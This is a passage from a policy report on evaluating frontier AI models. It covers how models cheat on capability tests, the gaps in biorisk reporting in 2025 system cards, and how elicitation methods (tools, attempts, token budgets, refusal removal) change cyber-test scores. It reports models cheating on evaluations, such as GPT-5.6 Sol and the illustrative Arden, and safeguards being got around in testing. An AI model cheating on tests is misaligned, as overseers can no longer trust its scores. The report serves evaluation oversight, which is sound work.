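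METR nevertheless called the exercise "an excellent step forward". It thinks developers share more technical detail when they know it will stay confidential, and that they can reasonably check that an outside evaluator has not accidentally published trade secrets. It also thinks evaluators and developers can more easily work out what a good outside evaluation involves without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. METR received information that outsiders usually lack, including the model's unedited reasoning and OpenAI's accounts of incidents inside the company.

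METR had somewhat better terms in a later evaluation. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended heavily on it. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers at least know how much they can't check, and a regulator with the power to demand documents could ask for the missing evidence.

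### What developers should report about cheating

Developers should describe in their model reports how they looked for cheating. A useful description covers who or what reviewed the transcripts, whether they reviewed all of them or a sample, and how much cheating the method missed when the developer tested it on known cases. Regulators can use *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US government's center for testing AI models (CAISI), as a standard for comparison. CAISI uses several AI reviewers to flag suspicious runs and people to check them. The AI reviewers were more reliable when CAISI gave them the intended solution to each task. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants shortcuts in the tasks so that software can detect when a model takes one. This avoids relying on a reviewer's judgment, at least for the planted shortcuts.

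The description should also include the rules the model received. When CAISI reviewed its own tests, it found that some prompts didn't prohibit looking up answers online, while another prohibited research that CAISI considered legitimate. If the rules are unclear, a score partly measures how a model interprets them.

Developers should then report how many runs involved cheating they found, broken down by the length or difficulty of the task. In Arden's test, 13 of the 50 runs involved cheating, and ten of those were on the two longest kinds of task, where there was already little evidence from honest runs. METR didn't publish this count for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers know that the model cheated more than others but not how often.

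Finally, developers should report the score with cheating runs counted as failures, counted as successes and left out, as METR did. An official needs no technical knowledge to ask for these three scores. If they are close, the cheating that the developer found hardly affects the conclusion. If they differ as much as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol, the developer should close the loopholes, state the rules clearly and run the affected tasks again.

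## Biological risk tests in 2025 model reports: results that did not support the conclusion

METR had too little reliable data to give GPT-5.6 Sol a score, but the biology tests that developers ran in spring 2025 produced plenty of scores, many of them near or above those of human experts. Yet OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each concluded that a model with such scores did not need stronger safeguards, and none fully explained why.

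### From a test score to "below the threshold"

A developer that wants to show a model isn't dangerous starts by identifying a threat. OpenAI's main concern in biology is a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Such a model would reach the "High" capability threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Nobody can safely test this directly, so the developer chooses a proxy, such as questions about why a laboratory experiment failed. It gives the same questions to people, usually experts, and their score is the human baseline. It then sets a cut-off, a score below which it will consider the threat ruled out. It should test the model and draw a conclusion only after these steps.

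Suppose virologists average 40% on such a test, and the developer of the imaginary model Arden decides in advance that a model scoring below that level can't give a novice expert help. A score of 25% would support the conclusion that Arden can't give such help, provided the threshold is sensible. A score of 60% wouldn't support that conclusion, but it wouldn't prove Arden is dangerous either, because an attacker also needs equipment, materials and practical skill. Ho and Berg (2025) make this point in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for Epoch AI. They treat low scores as a good sign that a model adds little risk but call high scores "highly ambiguous", so a developer with a high score needs some other evidence of safety.

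A developer has to set the cut-off before testing, because once it has seen the scores it can always place the cut-off just above them. The human baseline also depends on the question format. OpenAI and Anthropic both used virology questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. In OpenAI's version, the model picks one answer, and people average 40%. In Anthropic's, it must select every correct answer and no wrong ones, and experts average 22.1%. A score of 30% would be below the human average in OpenAI's version but above the expert average in Anthropic's.

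### OpenAI's four tests of o3

In April 2025 OpenAI concluded that o3 was below the High threshold in biology. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* describes four tests.

| Test | Result for o3 | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on five stages of creating a biological threat | Above 20% in every stage | None given |
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 multiple-choice questions | Above the baseline | 40% (average) |
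| Finding errors in laboratory protocols, 108 short-answer questions | One version above the median expert, the others below | 42% (median expert), 54% (experts' consensus) |
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down, multiple choice | Between the two baselines | 63% (expert at the 80th percentile), 80% (experts' consensus) |

OpenAI wrote that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but that this risk was limited because such experts already know so much. It judged its models to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. But none of the four tests involved a novice, and OpenAI did not say what score on any of them would have put o3 over the threshold, so a reader could not tell whether scoring ten points higher on every test would have changed its conclusion.

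### Stein-Perlman's criticism

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, made this complaint about all three developers in June 2025. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that the companies published strong test results from their models but didn't explain why those results indicated safety. Stein-Perlman also thought that poor elicitation made the models look weaker than they were.

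The essay claims that OpenAI's o3 matched or substantially outperformed the expert baseline on every test except the long questions, where it also did well. That is right for virology but only partly right for the other two tests. On the practical knowledge test, o3 beat the expert at the 80th percentile but not the experts' consensus. On the protocol test, the only version to beat the median expert was a helpful-only one with internet access, which led by 43% to 42%, or about one question. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) later lowered that result after further work to remove contamination, which put o3 below the median. The scores were therefore less alarming than Stein-Perlman suggested, but the essay's main complaint still holds, because OpenAI never stated which baseline mattered or what would have changed its conclusion.

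Google DeepMind explained even less. It reported six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared the results only with earlier Gemini models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three tests, and its scores were plausibly within the margin of error of theirs on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version of the test than it did.

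Anthropic's case is more complicated because it did publish cut-offs. In its system card for the Claude 4 models, Anthropic concluded that the smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, "remained below the thresholds of concern", but could not conclude the same about Claude Opus 4.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
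| Two long virology tasks, counting up to five attempts | Below 50% rules out danger; above 80% indicates it | 55% and 63.5% | 83% and 72% |
| SecureBio's virology questions | 22.1%, the expert average | Above | Above |
| Bioweapons knowledge, 33 questions | Expert level or better on at least 27 | 17 | 17 |

Sonnet 4 was therefore above the cut-off on SecureBio's questions and in the uncertain zone on the long tasks. Anthropic discounted SecureBio's questions as "saturated" because an earlier model had already exceeded the expert average. But if exceeding it was originally a warning sign, it remains one after several models have done so. Anthropic also had evidence from biosecurity specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte, who questioned Sonnet 4 at length and found it about as capable as its predecessor and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman replies that a model can be weaker than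 Opus 4 and still be dangerous.

Stein-Perlman also called two of the cut-offs "absurd", including the one for the knowledge questions. A model exactly as good as the experts would beat them on about half the questions, and both Claude models beat them on 17 of 33. A model at that level would fall below Anthropic's cut-off of 27 and be cleared, even though the test was meant to find out whether a novice with the model could perform like an expert.

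The three companies were more open than most competitors. A footnote in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* notes that Meta tested Llama 4 for biological risk but did not share the results.

### Anthropic's uplift trial

The other cut-off that Stein-Perlman called absurd was for an uplift trial, which compares people who have a model with people who don't. Such trials come closer to the real threat than a quiz does, but they are expensive. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and credited only Anthropic with running one.

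Anthropic recruited groups of eight to ten people and gave them up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Sonnet 4 42%, and the group with Opus 4 63%. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

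Ho and Berg point out that five times the control group's 25% would be 125%. Anthropic did not state the range of possible scores, but if the maximum was 100%, no model could have reached the level that Anthropic considered a significant added risk. The lower cut-off of 2.8 times, or a score of 70%, was reachable, and Anthropic used it sensibly. Opus 4's result was below it, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out danger.

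The margin of error explains why. Anthropic reported scores of 25% ± 13% for the control group, 42% ± 11% for Sonnet 4 and 63% ± 13% for Opus 4, but its description of the trial doesn't define the ±. If the ± figures are standard deviations, which measure how much participants' scores varied, and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6 times. That range includes 2.8, so the trial could not rule out a dangerous level of help. The interval for Sonnet 4 runs from about 1.2 to 2.5, which supports Anthropic's conclusion. But if the ± figures are 95% margins of error, Sonnet 4's interval extends to about 3.0, and the trial could not rule out a dangerous level of help from that model either. An official could settle this by asking Anthropic what the ± figures are.

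The official should also ask which checkpoint each group used. The Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released one. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect it to change the conclusion.

### Safeguards without proof of danger

Developers can avoid some of these difficulties by adding safeguards before they have proof that a model is dangerous. Anthropic did this for Opus 4 in May 2025, shortly before Stein-Perlman's essay. Its policy requires stronger protections for a model that has reached a capability threshold, and also for one that Anthropic has not yet shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic wrote that because Opus 4 had clearly improved on its predecessor, the company "could not rule out the need" for the stronger protections.

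Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company added separate programs that monitor requests and answers as they happen and block a narrow class of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic pays outsiders to look for ways around these filters. It also uses more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because a thief who had them could run it without any filters. One control limits how quickly data can leave Anthropic's systems, so that copying files this large would take long enough for somebody to notice.

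OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, a model related to o3 that can browse the web and run programs. OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but decided to treat the model as High. It reasoned that a series of small improvements can bring a model past a threshold even if none of them looks important alone.

The new agent's results on the four biology tests were similar to o3's. It did no better in virology, and it was still below the median expert on the protocol test. OpenAI had more evidence from outside experts this time. SecureBio's staff found that the agent's ability to search and combine sources would be particularly useful to a malicious actor. The agent answered four of ten very difficult questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so this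 comparison probably exaggerates the improvement. Seven other experts thought the agent would mainly benefit people who already had laboratory experience, and warned that its errors could set back even semi-experienced users by months.

Between April and July, OpenAI's decision changed far more than its scores did. This supports Stein-Perlman's point that the scores alone had not determined the conclusion, but it doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to be cautious. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* argues that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how much protection is enough. Ho and Berg thought Anthropic's precautions were largely justified, even though they found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons.

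Developers also have a good reason to keep some details secret, since a detailed test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker. Anthropic withholds some results and cut-offs from the public but shares its complete assessment with outside partners. This risk can't explain every omission, though, since the maximum score in the uplift trial, for example, would not help an attacker.

AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that by late August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all acknowledged that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. The case for releasing those models then depended on safeguards, so officials reviewing the models need evidence that the filters work and that the weights are hard to steal. The argument that a model is safe because it scores low on tests of dangerous capabilities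 still matters for smaller models such as Sonnet 4, and for other kinds of risk.

### What developers left out

Stein-Perlman's essay was one person's reading of the reports. A more systematic comparison later in 2025 used a checklist called STREAM. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) list 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests, in six categories: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and the interpretation of the results. They report consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

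Reed and two colleagues, who had all helped write the checklist, applied it to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They rated each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, the whole group settled disagreements, and the companies could object before publication. A developer that withheld sensitive details could still get credit if an outside party vouched for them.

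OpenAI at least partially satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its protocol test, but only 8 of 22 for its long questions. Anthropic's best result on any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The reports had different gaps. For virology, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline but no confidence intervals. A report combining the best practice from each would have at least partially satisfied 16 of 23 criteria.

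No report satisfied the other seven, even partially. None included a sample question, a full description of elicitation, or an explanation of which results would have led to a different conclusion. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" internally but had not published them. Anthropic published a cut-off for most tests but did not explain how it would combine the results when they conflicted, as they did for Sonnet 4. The more careful comparison therefore confirms Stein-Perlman's main complaint.

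Reed and colleagues also show that a test's format can hide progress. On OpenAI's version of the virology questions, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio tested the models on the harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had no reason to expect this criticism, because SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report. But an official who saw two identical scores could have asked whether the test could still tell the models apart.

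Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on 2026 reports, so it is hard to tell how much developers have improved. Outside evaluators now publish more. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives separate results for OpenAI's model, tested with the biological content filters turned off. In another 2026 assessment, SecureBio identified the checkpoint it tested, compared the model with human experts, and corrected other models' scores for refusals. The correction matters because two of those models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some tests and did better on the ones they answered. SecureBio plans to keep publishing reports when it thinks this would help transparency. These publications fill some of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found, but they don't show what result would change a developer's decision.

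### "No significant difference" and small trials

Some of the wording in 2026 reports can still mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* compares how two models handle forbidden content and defines "performs comparably" as "no statistically significant difference". A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one so large (usually less than 5% of the time). If a test is too small, even a large real difference will often not be statistically significant, so models that meet this definition may still perform very differently.

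In a 2024 pilot, Anthropic gave eight people basic laboratory tasks. Some used Claude and the others had only the internet. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign of uplift but adds that the pilot was not strong evidence either way. If there were four people in each group and each either passed or failed, the difference would have been statistically significant only if everyone with Claude had passed and everyone without it had failed. That could not happen here, because the internet-only group did surprisingly well on every task.

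A much larger trial took place in summer 2025. Anthropic was a sponsor of the study at the planning stage, through an industry group. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety filters. Participants worked for eight weeks, without human guidance, on five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks.

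Of the 77 people with models, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference was not significant, but the result is too imprecise to show that the models did not help. The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models that cut the completion rate by about three quarters and with models that multiplied it by 2.6. Two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead.

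The trial could have missed a doubling of the completion rate. Suppose the models did double it and the results came out almost exactly as expected, with 10 successes out of 77 against 5 out of 76. Chance alone would produce a lead at least that large about 15% of the time, so the result would not count as significant. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect, was only about 36% for an effect that would raise completion from 6.6% to about 12%. For an 80% chance of detecting a full doubling, they would have needed roughly 300 people in each group.

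The researchers expected about 19% of participants to complete the tasks without models and 40% with them. Seventy-five people per group would have been enough to detect that difference, but the tasks were much harder than expected. Statistical power depends on the number of successes as well as the number of participants, so a trial of 153 people can be uninformative if only nine succeed.

Other results from the trial suggest that the models helped a little. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without them, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A later analysis that combined all five tasks estimated that models raise the success rate on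 a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after they saw how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

The trial also shows how much a proxy can differ from the threat. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. Models evidently helped much less in the laboratory, where participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But Hong and colleagues caution against using their laboratory result as a worst-case estimate, because the mid-2025 models they tested are now several generations old and many participants made limited use of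 them. On the other hand, participants did not have to find materials or set up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

When a developer reports "no significant uplift", an official should ask for the confidence interval and compare its upper end with the smallest effect that would matter. The upper limit in Hong and colleagues' trial was 2.62 times. That would be just low enough for a developer that had decided in advance to accept anything up to 2.8 times, as Anthropic did for its planning trial. But the result doesn't rule out a doubling, so it wouldn't be enough if a doubling were too dangerous.

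## Cyber capability tests: weak results from weak elicitation

Failing a test of a dangerous ability shows only that a model couldn't do the tasks with the tools, time and instructions the testers gave it. Someone else may give it better ones. In biology, developers had high scores that were hard to reconcile with their conclusions. Cybersecurity tests often produced low scores, which seemed to show that the models lacked dangerous abilities. But in the best-known case, outsiders raised a model's score twentyfold without changing the model.

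### CyberSecEval 2 and Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests for language models. In some tests, the model had to read the source code of a small program and find an input that would exploit a flaw in it. In a "buffer overflow" test, the program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for its input, and an input that is too long overwrites neighboring data. Every model did poorly, and Meta concluded that they "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

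Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, considered the test unrealistically hard. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and it couldn't run the program to see what its input did. Human researchers test their guesses and try again, so Glazunov and Brand built a scaffold called Project Naptime that let a model do the same. The model could browse the code, run Python scripts, and watch the program in a debugger, which shows what happens in memory at each step. Naptime checked each answer automatically and allowed several independent attempts of up to 16 steps each.

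The top score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 0.05 to 1.00, where 1.00 means passing every test. On the "advanced memory corruption" tests, it rose from 0.24 to 0.76. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which Meta had also tested, achieved both new scores.

These comparisons combine the effects of better tools and more attempts, since the new scores were measured with 20 attempts allowed per test. Glazunov and Brand also published results that separate the two effects. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's scores, with the same improved crash detection in every memory corruption test.

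| Set-up | Buffer overflow | Advanced memory corruption, corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.26 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.55 |

In the buffer overflow tests, one attempt with tools did far better than 20 without them. In the memory corruption tests, tools and extra attempts each added 0.06 on their own, but together they added 0.29. A tester who tried one change at a time could have concluded that neither mattered much.

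The second column comes from a corrected version of the tests. Some of the original programs crashed whenever the input contained an unexpected character, so a model could pass without finding the intended flaw. Fixing this cut GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 0.76 to 0.55. Better elicitation had made the model look more capable partly by giving it more chances to trigger these crashes.

The prompt also affected scores. In its buffer overflow tests, Meta didn't tell models that they had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence to the prompt explaining this, the score of Google's small Gemini 1.5 Flash model rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

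Meta's conclusion may still have been right. Glazunov and Brand thought that models needed substantial progress before they could affect the daily work of security researchers, who must search large systems without knowing whether they contain a flaw. But a score of 0.05 was no evidence for Meta's conclusion. An official could have discovered this by asking whether the model was allowed to run the program it was attacking, as a real attacker could.

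### GPT-5 and XBOW

In August 2025 OpenAI concluded that GPT-5 was below the High threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. It based this on two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" challenges, the model has to find a hidden string, as in AISI's study of cheating. In cyber ranges, it has to plan an attack on a simulated network and chain many steps. The main version of GPT-5 did about as well as o3 on both. The GPT-5 model had 30 attempts at each of five range scenarios and solved none of them without hints.

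OpenAI elicited the model's abilities much better than Meta did, giving it standard hacking tools and many attempts. Yet a smaller version, GPT-5 mini, did better on the ranges. It solved one scenario twice without help, and with hints it became the first model to solve another. OpenAI said this was likely because the main version's attempts were typically shorter. If so, some of its failures came from stopping too soon, which testers may be able to change, and aren't evidence that it lacks the skill.

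OpenAI also cautioned that its results "likely represent lower bounds on model capability". A lower bound can't show that a model is below a threshold, so the conclusion needed other support. Some came from Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular. In its tests, GPT-5 had 50 turns per challenge and solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs judged that the model would give a moderately skilled attacker limited help.

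About a week after the launch, de Moor and Ziegler (2025) reported very different results in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*. Their company, XBOW, makes an automated system for penetration testing, in which a customer pays someone to try to break into its software. The system gives a model tools designed for language models and splits the work among specialized agents directed by a central coordinator. With GPT-5, it passed 79% of XBOW's internal benchmark, compared with 55% for the previous set-up, which combined Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini. It also broke into nearly twice as many real targets in the same time.

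XBOW also reported figures of 70% and 23%, which are shares of two different lists, not success rates on one test. In a single run, the GPT-5 agent found 70% of the flaws that the older agent had found, while the older agent found 23% of those that the GPT-5 agent had found.

XBOW sells this system, so it benefits when customers believe that a model needs XBOW's software to show its full ability. XBOW's *The Most Efficient Vulnerability Discovery Model We’ve Ever Tested* (2026) is openly a product announcement that introduces GPT-5.5 to the company's platform and praises the model's test results. Outsiders can't repeat the internal test behind the GPT-5 figures, though XBOW's commercial interest is no reason to assume the figures are false.

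The comparison also does not prove the title's claim. Both agents ran on XBOW's platform, so the results show what happened when XBOW changed the model and kept the scaffold. To measure what the platform adds to GPT-5, XBOW would have had to run the model with and without it on the same tasks, as Glazunov and Brand did with GPT-4 Turbo. The results also do not show that GPT-5 had reached the High threshold, and de Moor and Ziegler wrote that they did not dispute OpenAI's assessment. However, the results do weaken the impression that GPT-5 was no better at hacking than earlier models. XBOW had got little use out of o3, which GPT-5 only matched in OpenAI's tests.

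### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic faced a related criticism in 2025 over its conclusion that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software tasks that take people two to eight hours. It based this conclusion partly on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks, on which 100% is very roughly the level of a human expert. On the subset that Anthropic used, the new model scored 24% and its predecessor 21%, but METR had already got 51% from the predecessor.

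If those figures are comparable, changing the tester made ten times as much difference as changing the model. Anthropic wrote that the figures were not directly comparable because of differences in infrastructure. Some of the gap may also come from the choice of tasks and from how METR combined its runs. But Anthropic did not say how much came from weaker elicitation, and a reader would need to know that before accepting a low score as a sign of safety.

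The critics also objected that Anthropic counted only single attempts on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic had earlier planned to count such a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, because it reasoned that somebody could probably raise a 10% success rate substantially and fairly easily.

### What raises a score, and by how much

The evidence on better tools goes back furthest. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models in a basic scaffold with models in the best scaffold that outsiders had built at the time. On SWE-bench, the gap was widest in late 2024, when the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. It has since narrowed, though AISI can't tell whether this is because newer models need less help or because scores are nearing the benchmark's maximum. Historically, a new model in a basic scaffold did not match the previous generation's model in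 the best one. A developer that tests its new model in a basic scaffold may therefore report less ability than outsiders can already get from an older model.

A scaffold's settings can matter as much as its tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example from puzzle games. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled OpenAI's staff, so they looked for a cause. The score tripled when they let the model keep its earlier reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses the record of past work so that a long run fits in the model's limited memory. A developer is less likely to investigate a low score on a hacking test, because that result suits it.

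Giving a model more attempts improves its results on tests of dangerous capabilities, as it does in mathematics, and also catches rare successes. OpenAI first gave its ChatGPT agent 16 attempts at one of its cyber range scenarios, and the agent failed every time. With 30 attempts, it succeeded once. If its true success rate was one in 30, it had a 58% chance of failing all of the first 16, so those failures were weak evidence that it couldn't complete the scenario. OpenAI reported results as pass@12, the estimated chance of at least one success in 12 attempts, which is 40% for one success in 30.

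The best measurements concern the computing budget. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private hacking tests with limits far above the usual level. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, with compaction, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, 20 times what it had given GPT-5. About 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved at 10 million tokens but were solved at 50 million. Models from November 2025 onward made much better use of the extra budget than older ones, so limits that had little effect on older models' results now understate what newer models can do.

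AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points to the success rate. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern, with no plateau, across two cyber ranges and seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. In April 2026, AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its ranges, and the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

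Extra computing doesn't improve results on every test. The Decoder reports that on HealthBench, a medical test, all the models stopped improving within the standard budget. AISI thinks a larger budget helps most when a model can check its own work. Hacking allows this because the model can tell whether an attempted break-in worked. The evidence on software tasks is mixed. AISI measured a gain of about 25% on one programming benchmark when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens, but METR's results suggest that the gains may not continue at very high budgets on all such tasks.

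A small budget can be good enough for comparing models, even though absolute scores often change with a larger one. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, models got five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens for each. AISI acknowledged that it had made no special effort at elicitation and had probably underestimated the downloadable models slightly. Yet when it repeated the comparison on a larger set of tasks with 50 million tokens, twenty times the original budget, each downloadable model still matched the same commercial ones.

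Removing refusals can turn a score of zero into a nearly perfect one. In SecureBio's biology tests of GPT-5, which OpenAI included in its system card, the ordinary version refused every request in the tests that required long answers or tool use. The helpful-only version, which was trained not to refuse, scored 97.5% on one of those tests. But on ordinary question sets, where refusals were rare, the helpful-only version sometimes did worse. On questions about human pathogens it scored 42.9%, against 53.7% for the ordinary version. Training a model not to refuse may reduce its ability somewhat, so testers need results from both versions. Sometimes simpler methods are enough. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, AISI got around the refusals by retrying a few times.

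The last way to improve elicitation is extra training, for instance on examples of solved tasks. Glazunov and Brand pointed out that people could use Naptime to record such examples, but neither they nor AISI's token experiments measured what training on them would add. A developer that skips extra training therefore can't use their figures to estimate what it missed. The developer of a commercial model controls who can train it and on what, but anyone can train a downloadable model, and its developer can't withdraw it after release.

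### AISI's hardest network

By late 2026, the strongest models no longer failed AISI's tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes its hardest cyber range, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Three OpenAI models tried to break in without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

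*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours in the headline and cost about $50. Its medians were 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

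Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the conditions that AISI disclosed, which don't all shift the result in the same direction.

| Condition | Effect on the models' chance of success |
|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards switched off | Higher than in public use |
| No security team watching or responding | Higher than against a well-defended company |
| Setup error that gave extra access at the start | Higher than for an attacker starting outside the network |
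| No deliberately planted way in | Lower than in AISI's earlier ranges |
| No internet access | Probably lower, since the models couldn't look up information |
| Small network without cloud systems or real users | Unclear, with fewer ways in but less to search |

The safeguards matter most to someone judging the product OpenAI sells. AISI tested a pre-release version, and OpenAI says it launched the model with tighter protections. Switching the safeguards off was correct for judging what the model can do, and the result matters in practice because AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested.

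The setup error gave the models no passwords, but it put them in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold. Real attackers often get one, so the result is still evidence of a real danger, though it shows less about whether the models could break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately. The lack of a security team limits the test more. AISI had noted that models weren't penalized for setting off alarms in its earlier ranges. Zero Energy has automated defenses but no people to respond, so it can't show whether the Astra models would avoid detection for 15 hours.

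OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", the top level of its framework. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI thinks its result supports the rating. It is debatable whether a network with no active defenders counts as hardened, but wrongly counting it as hardened would only lead to more caution than necessary.

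For GPT-5.6 Sol, by contrast, the same conditions make the result more convincing, because it failed even with its safeguards off, a head start and no defenders. But AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. And if Sol had 12 attempts, like GPT-6.2 Astra, failing all of them would still be consistent with a true success rate as high as 22%.

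A test this hard also can't distinguish a fairly capable model from an incapable one, because both score zero. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, which tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Sol succeeded 14% of the time on easy challenges, 15% on medium and 17% on hard, while GPT-6 Astra's rates were 63%, 30% and 39%. OpenAI had rated Sol High, one level below Critical. An official who saw only the Zero Energy result would have badly underestimated Sol.

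### How much elicitation is enough

Testers disagree about when to stop elicitation. Some want to match what a realistic attacker could do, which is the EU Code's minimum, while others want to find the most the model can do under any conditions. AISI leans towards the second view and writes that policymakers need "accurate capability ceiling estimates, not point estimates at fixed budgets".

The argument for realistic testing is that results obtained with extraordinary effort can reflect the testers' skill as much as the model's. XBOW's coordinator contains the company's own security expertise. A novice criminal has nothing like it, so a success on XBOW's platform overstates the help such a person would get from GPT-5 alone. A hostile state could build something similar, so XBOW's results are more relevant to that threat than OpenAI's. A developer that chooses the realistic standard therefore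 has to specify which attacker it has in mind.

Evaluators also have to guess what an attacker will have later. Scaffolds improve after a model's release, and XBOW needed about a week to fit GPT-5 into a system that OpenAI had not tested. These later improvements are the main argument for trying to elicit a model's maximum capability, and the argument is strongest for downloadable models.

There may be no maximum score for testers to find. If every doubling of the token budget adds the same number of points and no plateau appears, each further gain costs twice as much as the last, and the tester has to stop somewhere. A large developer can still afford to test at high budgets. At 50 million tokens, AISI's runs cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of AISI's 96 tasks would cost roughly $10,000.

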